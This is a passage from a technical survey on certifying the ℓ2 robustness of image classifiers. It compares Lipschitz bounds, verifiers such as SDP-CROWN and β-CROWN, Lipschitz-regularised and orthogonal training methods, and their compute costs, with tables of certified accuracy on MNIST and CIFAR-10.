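This fails if we add 100 neurons to the example that all take one further input x₀ and have no effect on the score. The true minimum is still 10, but the layer's spectral norm rises from 1 to 10 because moving x₀ by 1 moves all the new neurons by 1. A ball of radius 10 contains every corner of the box for the original 100 neurons, so SDP-CROWN's bound falls back to −35. The product bound falls to −80.

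The values the layer can reach form an ellipsoid that is long only in the direction in which the new neurons rise together, and ten times narrower in the others. An extension of SDP-CROWN replaces the ball with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons, but it scales all the axes by a common factor, which here is again 10. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, calculate that in the worst direction such an enclosure can be too wide by a factor equal to the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the suitably rescaled weight matrix.

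Their method avoids the new enclosure by describing the inputs to a layer's ReLUs as the image Wx + b of a set that contains the previous layer's outputs. This keeps the directions and correlations that W creates. Each neuron gets its own multiplier λ_i, and the term λr² in the formula for h becomes σr², where σ must be at least the largest eigenvalue of Wᵀ diag(λ) W. In the example, the multipliers of the 100 irrelevant neurons can go to zero, which removes the large norm from the calculation and returns the bound to 10.

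Enforcing the eigenvalue condition exactly would require a large semidefinite program at every step. Chiu and colleagues instead use the fact that no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix M exceeds the largest of the row sums

M_ii + Σ_{j≠i} (l_j/l_i) |M_ij|,

whatever positive numbers l_i one chooses. SLL layers have the same inequality built in, with the parameters q_i in place of l_i. Here an optimiser tunes the l_i after training, separately for each verification problem. The row sums are practical for convolutions because M_ij is zero unless some position of the kernel covers both i and j.

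The method also optimises the slopes g freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. On the regularised networks in the experiments below, the balls from the spectral norms are already nearly tight, so Chiu and colleagues keep them, and the improvement over SDP-CROWN must come mostly from the slopes. On the ordinary networks they add the affine image, but only for the first layer. They tested these changes separately, averaging the bounds over 20 images and nine rival classes per image. On ordinary networks, freeing the slopes, adding the affine image and tuning the l_i each tightened the bound further.

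### What branch-and-bound adds

β-CROWN uses α-CROWN's lines within branch-and-bound. For each neuron that it has split, an extra multiplier β enforces the sign of the neuron's input. BICCOS adds cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that it infers from cases it has already settled, and which rule out some combinations of on/off states elsewhere in the search.

Splitting every unstable neuron would remove all the upper lines, but the search may never get that far. In the original example with 100 inputs, each split removes one upper line and subtracts ½ from the constant of 50. Even along the most favourable path, the bound becomes positive only after 66 splits. β-CROWN would therefore have to resolve at least 2⁶⁶ cases to certify a prediction that the product bound certifies immediately.

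A better bound for each case makes the search much shorter. Chiu and colleagues keep β-CROWN's search but use their own bound in each case. They fix the λ_i and l_i at the values found before the first split, so they compute the most demanding term only once. This may loosen the bound after many splits, since those values are no longer the best.

### Networks with controlled norms

Chiu and colleagues ran all these verifiers on the same 14 ReLU networks, with a limit of 150 seconds per image for the branch-and-bound methods. Nine of the networks are Lipschitz-regularised and come from *SDP-CROWN*. Each was trained from scratch to reproduce the outputs of an ordinary trained network, with a penalty on the new network's spectral norms. The products of these norms range from 0.79 to 5.13.

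*SDP-CROWN* used the first 200 images of each test set, and Chiu and colleagues adopted its settings for these nine networks. Each image therefore changes the accuracy by half a percentage point. The attacked accuracy in the table comes from projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the image to reduce the margin. The other columns show certified accuracy in per cent.

| Regularised network | ℓ2 radius | Attacked | Product bound | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image method | With branch-and-bound |
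|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 1.0 | 50.5 | 29 | 1.5 | 39 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 0 | 16.5 | 17 | 81.5 | 84 | 84.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5 | 39 | 7.5 | 20 | 20 | 49 | 51.5 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5 | 33 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24/255 | 47 | 36.5 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 45 | 45.5 |
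| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 24/255 | 52.5 | 33 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 24/255 | 50 | 39.5 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 |

The product bound beats α-CROWN on all nine networks, and β-CROWN and BICCOS on eight. The exception is the MLP, a fully connected network with only 200 ReLUs, where those two verifiers can search enough cases to make up for their loose bounds.

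The main cause seems to be the box, as in the example with 100 inputs, rather than a flaw in how α-CROWN picks its lines. *SDP-CROWN* also tested a verifier that solves the full linear program, with the tightest ranges that linear programming can give. This verifier certified 9% of the images on the MLP, 10% on the MNIST ConvSmall and 24.5% on CNN-C, in each case far fewer than the product bound did. The remaining networks were too large for it.

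But the product bound also fails to certify many robust images. On the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge it certifies 47.5%, while the affine-image method with branch-and-bound certifies 70.5%, and no verifier could certify more than 72.5%. Across the nine networks, the product bound falls 7 to 26.5 points short of the attacked accuracy. The affine-image method with branch-and-bound comes within 2 points on every network, which is at most four images. Nearly all the images that survived the attack but that the product bound could not certify were therefore robust. Controlling the norms during training made the product bound useful, but it still misses provably robust images even on ConvDeep, where the product of the norms is only 0.79 and the affine-image method with branch-and-bound certifies 10 points more.

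SDP-CROWN raised certified accuracy by 2.5 to 16.5 points over the product bound on the nine networks. Most of this gain seems to come from looking at how the margin changes around each image, which a tighter Lipschitz bound over all inputs doesn't capture. *SDP-CROWN* also reports results for LipSDP, which computes such a bound, on six of the networks. LipSDP gained 1 to 2 points over the product bound on the three networks it could process whole, and at most half a point on the other three, where it had to work on blocks of two layers. LipSDP can itself be loose because it ignores the biases, so the true global constants may be smaller than these results suggest.

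The product bound in these experiments is already the sharper version that treats each rival class separately.

One result from the earlier experiments doesn't fit the table. *SDP-CROWN* reports that BM-Full, a traditional semidefinite verifier, certified 53% of the images on the MLP, where attacked accuracy was 54%. Chiu and colleagues report an attacked accuracy of 50.5% for what they describe as the same network, radius and settings. If the 200 images are also the same, the attack succeeded on at least five that BM-Full had certified. Those certificates would be false, perhaps because of numerical errors in the solver. A change in the set-up that neither paper mentions could also explain the difference.

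### Ordinary networks

The other five networks come from earlier work and have products of norms between 325 and 1,132. Judging by their names, three were trained adversarially, but none had a penalty on its norms. The percentages are again multiples of half a point, which is consistent with using 200 images.

| Ordinary network | ℓ2 radius | Attacked | Product bound | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image method | With branch-and-bound |
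|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98 | 0 | 3 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 75.5 | 0 | 5 | 24 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 |

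A large product bound is weak evidence that a network is fragile. The product bound certifies nothing here, because with a product of 1,132 the simple certificate requires a margin of about 240 to guarantee a radius of 0.15. Yet the affine-image method with branch-and-bound proves that 86.5% of the images are classified correctly and robust at that radius. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, it certifies 96.5% at 0.25, although the product of the norms is still 514.

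SDP-CROWN does much worse on these networks than on the regularised ones, because its balls grow with the norms. On CNN-A-Adv it certifies fewer images than β-CROWN does. Switching to the affine-image method, without any branching, raises certified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 points. Branch-and-bound adds another 4.5 to 17.5 points, compared with at most 5.5 on the regularised networks. It may add less on the regularised networks because the better bounds had already settled most of the images.

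The best certified accuracy is still 2 to 14.5 points below the accuracy under attack. It is unknown how many of the images in that gap are robust.

The results don't show that ordinary training produces networks with useful ℓ2 certificates. The CIFAR-10 network trained without adversarial examples was tested only at 8/255, less than a quarter of the usual benchmark radius of 36/255. The two networks tested at 32/255 appear to be the adversarially trained ones. All five networks are small, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

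### What about orthogonal networks with MaxMin?

All 14 networks use ReLUs, the only activation Chiu and colleagues' method currently supports. Their results therefore don't settle how much a margin verifier could add on networks with orthogonal layers and MaxMin.

A tighter verifier could in principle certify larger radii. In such a network, every score difference has a gradient of length √2 wherever the gradient exists. If no pair of neurons changes order within the certified radius, the network is linear there and the certificate m/√2 is the exact distance to the decision boundary. A margin verifier can certify a larger radius only if some pairs change order, because the gradient may then turn and the score difference may stop falling at its maximum rate. How often this happens around real images has to be measured. The gain in certified accuracy is at most the gap between certified and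 attacked accuracy.

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* comes closest to such a test, but its main experiments measure Lipschitz constants, not certified accuracy. They use MNIST networks with MaxMin activations, adversarial training and no norm constraints. For a five-layer network with 64 neurons per layer, the extended LipSDP lowers the bound on the Lipschitz constant from 521 to 387, while the steepest slope among 200,000 sampled inputs is 232. For an 18-layer network with 32 neurons per layer, the bound drops from 73,405 to 17,432, but the steepest sampled slope is only 267. As the paper points out, networks with orthogonal layers need no such estimate because their constant of 1 is already tight.

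The paper also tried to reuse the ReLU version of LipSDP by writing MaxMin in terms of ReLUs:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a).

LipSDP then gives MaxMin a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1 because, as before, it cannot exclude the impossible pattern in which both ReLUs are on and both outputs equal a. This looseness compounds with depth. On the five-layer network with 64 neurons per layer, this approach gives a bound of 623, which is looser than the product bound.

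This problem comes from the choice of formula, however. One can write the minimum as a − ReLU(a − b), so that a single ReLU serves both outputs. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes in a and b, let v = d₁ − d₂ be the change in the ReLU's input, and let t be the change in its output. The squared change in the two outputs is then

(d₂ + t)² + (d₁ − t)² = d₁² + d₂² − 2t(v − t).

LipSDP already uses the fact that t(v − t) is never negative, so it would recover the constant of 1. Verifiers built for ReLUs could therefore handle MaxMin without this loss if they support the extra connections that carry a and b past the ReLU. Their margin bounds might still be too loose to improve on m/√2.

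*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) compares CROWN, the predecessor of α-CROWN, with the Lipschitz bounds of 1-Lipschitz networks. The task is conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability. On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz approach gave less pessimistic guarantees under attack. But each method ran on a network trained to suit it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the verifier from that of the network.

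## Does it help to train with a tighter bound?

The verifiers in the previous section work on a trained network, but a tighter bound can also be used during training. For a Lipschitz-regularised network, the training program computes a bound on the Lipschitz constant at every step and includes it in the loss, so the network learns to classify well while keeping the bound small. A tighter bound should restrict the network less for the same certified radius, but it takes more computation. It may also be unnecessary, because training can change the network until even the product bound is fairly tight.

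### Training with the product bound

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, used the product bound to train networks with standard layers. Their method, GloRo, adds an extra class that gets the highest score whenever the margin is too small to certify the target radius. That class's score includes the product bound, so training can lower the loss by raising margins or by shrinking the layers' norms.

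GloRo computes the norms with power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the weight matrix W and its transpose in turn until the vector settles in the direction that W stretches most. The weights change little between training steps, so GloRo starts from the previous step's vector and needs only a few iterations. The resulting norms can be slightly too small, but this doesn't affect the certificates if they use norms computed by running power iteration to convergence once after training.

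On CIFAR-10, GloRo certified 58.4% of the test images at radius 36/255 with 6C2F, a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. The best earlier deterministic method, box constrained propagation (BCP), certified 51.3% with the same layout. BCP uses a tighter bound because it intersects the ball given by the layer norms with a box of possible neuron values around each image. But the two networks also had different activations, which mattered more than the bound.

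LiResNet (2023) adapts this kind of training to deeper networks with residual blocks, which add their input to their output. If a block contains an activation, the simple bound adds the norms of the two branches and ignores any cancellation between them. LiResNet puts the activation after the block instead of in the residual branch, so the block computes x + Wx, a single linear map whose norm power iteration can find directly. For W = −½I, adding the norms gives 1.5, while the norm of I + W is 0.5.

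Leino and colleagues also proved that a bound over all inputs can, in principle, certify as much as local bounds. If local Lipschitz constants certify a radius ε at every point of some finite set, then there is another classifier that agrees with the first on those points and certifies the same radius at all of them with its global constant. For two classes, the signed distance function discussed earlier gives such a classifier, since each certified point lies more than ε from the decision boundary. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a classifier, or that the product bound will be tight for it.

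### Why training tightens the product bound

For the GloRo network trained on CIFAR-10, the product bound was 15.8, and a search for steep points showed that the true global constant was at least 11.0, so the bound was at most 1.44 times too large. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 classes, the figures were 12.5 and 5.9. This is far from exact, but ordinary networks can have product bounds many orders of magnitude above the steepest slope found.

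Kuang and colleagues attribute the improvement to spare parameters, which allow many different settings of the weights to give the same function. Some of these settings have a much smaller product bound, and if the loss includes the bound, gradient descent can move towards them without making the predictions worse. In their simplified network without activations described earlier, minimising the product bound brings it down to exactly 1, the true Lipschitz constant.

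The earlier diagonal example shows how this works with ReLUs. Replacing the 3s with any a ≥ 1 leaves the function unchanged and gives a product bound of a². A penalty on the bound therefore pushes a down to 1, where the bound is exact. Training then does the rescaling that LipSDP would otherwise do afterwards with its multipliers.

Training cannot remove all the looseness in this way. The usual ReLU network for |x| has a product bound of at least 2, twice the true Lipschitz constant, however its two neurons are rescaled. Training with the product bound therefore penalizes a ReLU network for representing |x| as if the constant were at least 2, which tends to steer the network away from this function. A MaxMin network can represent |x| with a product bound of 1, so its penalty matches the true constant.

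That may explain why the activation matters so much. In results collected by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, GloRo with the 6C2F layout certifies 49.3% with ReLU, two points less than BCP, and 58.4% with MaxMin.

### Local bounds

Even an exact global constant may be much larger than the slope around a typical image. For GloRo's CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues searched for steep points near images and found that local constants averaged at least 3.7, about a quarter of the product bound. The true average may be higher because the search can miss steep points, but it seems a local bound could be tighter than the product bound.

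Huang and colleagues compute a tighter bound for every training image. They pass a box around the image through the network to get a range for each neuron's input within the target radius. If a ReLU's input cannot be positive within that radius, its output is always zero there, so they delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Deleting rows and columns never increases a spectral norm, so the product of the remaining norms is at most the ordinary product bound. This bound can still be loose if the directions that successive layers stretch most do not line up.

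The method caps each ReLU at a trainable threshold so that more neurons can be left out of the bound. A neuron is then constant if its input stays either below zero or above the threshold, and an extra loss term encourages both cases. A similar cap on MaxMin's outputs extends the method to MaxMin networks.

For the 6C2F network on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, replacing the product bound with the local bound raised certified accuracy from 49.3% to 51.3% with GloRo's loss and from 51.3% to 54.3% with BCP's. Clean accuracy rose by five to six points with both losses. With GloRo's loss, the gain in certified accuracy ranged from 5.7 points on MNIST at radius 1.58 to 0.7 points on a smaller CIFAR-10 network and none on Tiny-ImageNet, where the network layouts also differed.

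Most of the gain depends on including the local bound in the training loss. When Huang and colleagues applied the local bound to a network already trained with BCP, certified accuracy rose by only half a point, to 51.8%. Their own network, trained with the local bound, reaches 54.3% when certified with it. With the global bound, that network reaches 51.0%, about the same as the BCP network. Training with the local bound made the network flatter around the images but did not lower the global bound enough to certify more of them.

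Training also adapts networks to errors in the bound. The local bound involves a different matrix for every image, so reusing power iteration's vectors means storing one per image and layer. Huang and colleagues tried starting from random vectors instead. With two iterations per step, the network reached 76.7% clean accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy. Two iterations from a random start underestimate the norms, and training had apparently produced weights for which the underestimate was severe. Certified accuracy was 51.6% with ten iterations from random vectors and 54.3% with two iterations from stored vectors.

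### LipLT

A global bound can also be tightened without solving a semidefinite program. LipLT, the method from *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, splits each ReLU into a linear part and a remainder:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The remainder has a Lipschitz constant of only ½. For a network with one hidden layer, bounding the two parts separately gives

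½‖W₂W₁‖₂ + ½‖W₂‖₂‖W₁‖₂.

This is the average of the product bound and the norm of the network with every neuron on, so it never exceeds the product bound. With three linear layers, the same step gives the average of four terms:

¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖₂ + ‖W₃W₂‖₂‖W₁‖₂ + ‖W₃‖₂‖W₂W₁‖₂ + ‖W₃‖₂‖W₂‖₂‖W₁‖₂).

LipLT averages over all 2^(K−1) ways of cutting the chain of K matrices into pieces. One term in the average is the product bound, so LipLT can improve on that bound by a factor of at most 2^(K−1), which is 128 for the eight linear layers of 6C2F. A recursion computes the average without listing every term. Power iteration needs only matrix-vector products, so the program never multiplies two large matrices.

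On the diagonal example, LipLT gives 5, between the product bound of 9 and LipSDP's exact value of 1. For |x|, LipLT gives the exact value, 1, because W₂W₁ is zero and the second term is half the product bound of 2. A ReLU network trained with LipLT can therefore use absolute values without the bound overestimating their Lipschitz constant, as can a MaxMin network trained with the product bound. Some of the benefit of a tighter bound may therefore come from fixing a problem with ReLU that changing the activation would also fix.

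The training loss rewards large certified radii, computed with a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. On the resulting MNIST network, these pairwise constants average 64.1 with LipLT and 266 with the product bound. √2 times the product bound of the whole network would be 2,760. Treating the pairs separately tightened the bound by a factor of about 10, and LipLT tightened it by another factor of about 4. At radius 1.58, LipLT certifies 63.4% of the test images, while the product bound certifies barely 1%. This comparison is unfair to the product bound, because nothing in the network's training kept that bound small.

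The table compares methods on the 6C2F layout, on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. All figures are percentages.

| Bound used in training | Loss | Activation | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | GloRo | ReLU | 70.7 | 63.8 | 49.3 |
| Local bound | GloRo | ReLU (capped) | 76.4 | 69.2 | 51.3 |
| Norms and box | BCP | ReLU | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| Local bound | BCP | ReLU (capped) | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |
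| LipLT | Certified radius | ReLU | 74.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| Product bound | GloRo | MaxMin | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| Local bound | BCP | MaxMin (capped) | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |
| None needed (orthogonal, Cayley) | Its own | MaxMin | 75.3 | 67.7 | 59.2 |

LipLT's certified accuracy is 14.9 points higher than that of GloRo with ReLU, and 5.8 points higher than that of GloRo with MaxMin. But the loss and the pairwise constants changed along with the bound, and the published comparison doesn't separate their effects. Changing only the target radius in the loss moved an AOL network's certified accuracy by more than 15 points, so the loss could account for much of LipLT's gain.

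The advantage also shrinks or disappears on other datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255, the LipLT network certified 18.0%, compared with 22.4% for GloRo with MaxMin. On MNIST, LipLT's reported 7.5-point lead is over Huang and colleagues' local bound, and the GloRo baseline in that comparison is a ReLU network that certified 50.1%. Leino and colleagues had reported 62.8% for GloRo with MaxMin, 0.6 points below LipLT.

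### Training with LipSDP

LipSDP is tighter still, but its matrix inequality is hard to enforce while the weights change. In 2021, Pauli and colleagues trained networks with the inequality as a constraint, which required solving semidefinite programs repeatedly. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* describes such methods as restricted to small models. In 2025, ul Abdeen and colleagues reduced the work by imposing the inequality on random low-dimensional subspaces. The inequality can hold on those subspaces and fail on others, so a certificate still needs a valid bound for the finished network.

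The Sandwich layer needs no solver, because every choice of its free parameters satisfies LipSDP's inequality. Kuang and colleagues compared networks using Sandwich, AOL, CPL or SLL layers with networks trained under a penalty on the product bound. All the networks were small, with hidden layers of 100 neurons, and classified MNIST digits. The penalty's weight rose whenever the product bound was above a target and fell whenever the bound was below it, so the bound settled near the target.

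They applied the penalty to a ReLU network and to a network with their own activation, the quadrature nonlinearity. In its basic form, this activation replaces each input x with the pair (cos x, sin x). The squared slopes of the pair sum to sin²x + cos²x = 1, so small changes in the input keep their length. But the activation doubles the number of values, and the next matrix can discard some of them, so the product bound may not be exact.

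The table gives the training loss at three of the ten target constants.

| Target constant | Sandwich | CPL | SLL | AOL | ReLU, product bound | Quadrature, product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00044 | 0.00031 | 0.00040 | 0.017 | 0.0033 | 0.00055 |
| 27.8 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

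At a target of 10, the ReLU network trained with the product bound has 7.5 times the loss of Sandwich, which also uses ReLUs but has a tighter bound. Changing the activation to quadrature removes most of that difference, even with the product bound. This fits the idea that tighter bounds mainly help ReLU networks. At a target of 100, both networks trained with the product bound have a lower loss than Sandwich.

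Kuang and colleagues conclude that the product bound can be more effective than the semidefinite methods, because quadrature has the lowest loss at seven of the ten targets. But those seven are all among the looser targets, which matter less for robustness. When cross-entropy is small, the margin is at least about minus the logarithm of the loss. At a target of 10, the average losses correspond to margins of about 8.1 for CPL, 7.5 for quadrature and 5.7 for the ReLU network, which give certified radii of about 0.57, 0.53 and 0.40. At a target of 100, the same calculation gives quadrature a radius of about 0.13. These are rough figures for training images, but they suggest that the largest radii come from the tightest targets, where CPL is slightly ahead.

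The experiment did not measure certified accuracy, and test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target. It also left out MaxMin networks because they took too long to train. Those would have been the closest comparison, since MaxMin preserves the length of gradients too.

### Regularised layers against orthogonal layers

If training can make the product bound nearly tight, building a network whose bound is exact may add little. Lai and colleagues, who introduced BRO in 2025, compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 with extra generated training images. Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was as follows:

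| Layers | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz-regularised, as in LiResNet | 78.1% |
| BRO | 78.3% |
| SOC | 78.2% |
| Cayley | 77.7% |

The regularised layers are within 0.2 points of the best orthogonal ones and slightly ahead of Cayley. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so the differences are too small to rank the four. At least in this setting, orthogonal layers are not necessary for high certified accuracy.

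Despite the near-tie, the regularised network's bound may have been somewhat looser than the orthogonal networks' bounds, with the greater freedom of its weights making up for the difference. A regularised layer can suppress directions that carry no useful information, while an orthogonal matrix must stretch every direction equally. If the regularised network's bound is loose, a better Lipschitz estimate could certify more images without retraining. A better estimate wouldn't help a network that preserves the length of gradients throughout, because its bound is already tight.

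## What does each approach cost in compute, and how large a network can it handle?

For 1-Lipschitz networks, nearly all the extra computation for certification happens during training. A bound over all inputs, such as LipSDP's, takes one calculation per trained network. Verifiers that bound the margin directly, such as SDP-CROWN and β-CROWN, must run separately for each image.

### Training a 1-Lipschitz network

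Keeping the weights orthogonal takes extra work at every update, but much of that work does not depend on batch size, so the extra work per image falls as batches grow. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers that uses this fact. Its default convolution extends BCOP to the strides, groupings and dilations that modern networks use. It computes an explicit orthogonal kernel and passes it to the standard convolution routine. On ImageNet with batches of 256 images, they report that training takes at most 1.13 times as long as with unconstrained convolutions, with a typical slowdown of about 10%.

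The library also speeds up SOC. It computes the truncated exponential once per update and stores it as a single kernel, instead of applying several convolutions to every image. A better normalisation of the weights cuts the number of terms from six to three or four.

The 10% refers to the time for the same amount of training, but Boissin and colleagues note that losses designed for certification typically need longer training schedules. If a network needs twice as many epochs and each takes 1.13 times as long, training takes 2.26 times as long as ordinary training.

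Hu and colleagues timed LipNeXt on ImageNet against LiResNet, which is Lipschitz-regularised, and BRONet, which uses BRO layers. They used a machine with eight H100 data-centre GPUs. The largest LipNeXt ran on two such machines, so the researchers converted its time to the equivalent for one.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
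| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

The smaller LipNeXt has nearly 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but takes less time per epoch, partly because it trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that modern GPUs process quickly. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in bfloat16, so Hu and colleagues ran it with 32-bit numbers. They estimate that BRONet's complex arithmetic takes about as much memory and computation as 64-bit numbers would.

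LipNeXt's optimiser adds at most five matrix multiplications per weight matrix at each update. For a d × d matrix, the forward and backward passes take about 3Nd² scalar multiplications, where N is the number of pixel positions in the batch, and the optimiser adds up to 5d³. With d = 4,096 and a batch of 256 images with 16 × 16 positions each, the optimiser adds about 10% to the work of the two passes, and doubling the batch size halves that percentage.

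The optimiser also needs more memory than standard Adam. Every few steps, it returns to an earlier copy of the weights and applies only half of the movement since then, which stabilises training. This requires storing a second copy of each matrix and a running sum of the updates, which together take up 16 gigabytes for two billion parameters in 32-bit numbers.

### One bound per network

The product bound takes about a second or less, even on the largest networks in the verifier comparisons. LipSDP takes far longer because its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. *SDP-CROWN* gives the times for nine regularised networks on a single V100, an older data-centre GPU. The neuron counts below are calculated from the networks' layer sizes and include the inputs. A dash means the calculation would have taken too long.

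| Network | Inputs and hidden neurons | Product bound | LipSDP in two-layer blocks | LipSDP on the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 984 | 0.02 s | 19 s | 62 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 5,588 | 0.1 s | 15 min | 0.9 h |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 5,640 | 0.2 s | 0.5 h | 1 h |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 7,924 | 0.2 s | 1.2 h | – |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 9,316 | 0.2 s | 1.7 h | – |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 9,828 | 0.3 s | 1.9 h | – |
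| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 19,706 | 0.3 s | – | – |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 48,848 | 1 s | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 65,536 | 1.2 s | – | – |

Between the MLP and the MNIST ConvSmall, the neuron count grows 5.7-fold and the time for the whole network grows about 52-fold. Memory becomes a problem too. If stored in full with 64-bit numbers, the matrix for the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge would take up 34 gigabytes, more than the V100's 32. Methods that exploit the matrix's sparsity can handle larger networks.

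On the networks it can handle, LipSDP takes little time per image, since 1.9 hours spread over 10,000 test images is 0.7 seconds each. The bigger drawbacks are the limit on network size and the small benefit. LipSDP certified at most two percentage points more images than the product bound on these networks.

Syed and Hu computed closed-form bounds, which don't require solving a semidefinite program, for random networks with 100 layers of up to 160 neurons each, or up to 16,000 neurons in total. ECLipsE-GC took less time than ECLipsE-Fast because it adds up matrix entries instead of computing singular values. It was also tighter on these networks, with a bound of 67.6 compared with 74.6 at 100 neurons per layer. On a three-layer MNIST network with 400 neurons per layer, it was looser, at 21.4 compared with 19.9. Users have to tune a scaling factor in each formula, so finding a good bound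 requires repeating the calculation several times.

Semidefinite methods also scale poorly to large networks in control engineering, where a neural network steers a physical system. Wang and colleagues combine scalable Lipschitz estimates with a decomposition of the network, so that the size of the final stability condition depends only on the widths of the last two layers. Adding layers then requires more estimates but does not enlarge the condition.

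Mixed-integer programs have handled only much smaller networks, such as those with 60 or 70 hidden neurons in the LipMIP experiments.

### A certificate for every image

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the certificate adds almost nothing to the cost of making the prediction. Other verifiers have to do much more. Chiu and colleagues report these average times in seconds per image:

| Network | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image method | Affine-image method with branch-and-bound | β-CROWN |
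|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP (regularised) | 1.38 | 1.93 | 2.10 | 8.36 | 48.87 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge (regularised) | 11.08 | 38.51 | 7.72 | 14.27 | 139.02 |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV (ordinary) | 2.46 | 7.80 | 4.39 | 6.99 | 147.47 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR (ordinary) | 2.33 | 7.42 | 21.05 | 40.28 | 104.56 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv (ordinary) | 2.51 | 8.04 | 24.57 | 49.05 | 122.15 |

The full CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. Certifying all of them one at a time would take about 40 hours at 14.27 seconds each, and about 136 hours at 49.05 seconds each. At those speeds, 200 images take 48 minutes and 2.7 hours, which probably explains why such small samples are common. Each image can be certified independently, so using more GPUs shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

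Traditional solvers are even slower. *SDP-CROWN* reports that BM-Full, a full semidefinite verifier, took 0.3 hours per image on the MLP. At that rate, 10,000 images would take 125 days, even on this small network. The verifier that solves the full linear program took 0.6 hours per image on the MNIST ConvSmall, which would be 250 days for 10,000 images.

Network size alone does not reliably predict verification time. ConvLarge has seven times as many neurons as CNN-A-Adv, but the affine-image method with branch-and-bound needs less than a third of the time per image on it. One reason is that the method leaves fewer images undecided on ConvLarge. On CNN-A-Adv, 14.5% of the images survived the attack but remained uncertified. If each ran to the 150-second limit, these images account for 22 of the 49 seconds in the average. The same calculation for ConvLarge gives 3 of 14 seconds.

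Times from the two papers are not directly comparable. Chiu and colleagues used a server with four RTX 4090s, which are newer consumer GPUs. SDP-CROWN's time per image on ConvLarge fell from 73 seconds in its original paper to 38.51 in theirs, while α-CROWN's fell from 47 to 11.08. The change in hardware and settings evidently did not speed up every method equally.

Which approach takes less computation overall depends on how many images need a certificate. Suppose an ordinary network takes 100 GPU-hours to train and orthogonal layers add 13%. In those extra 13 hours, the same GPU could certify about 3,300 images at 14.27 seconds each. For more images than that, the 1-Lipschitz network takes less computation, provided it does not also need to be larger or train for longer.

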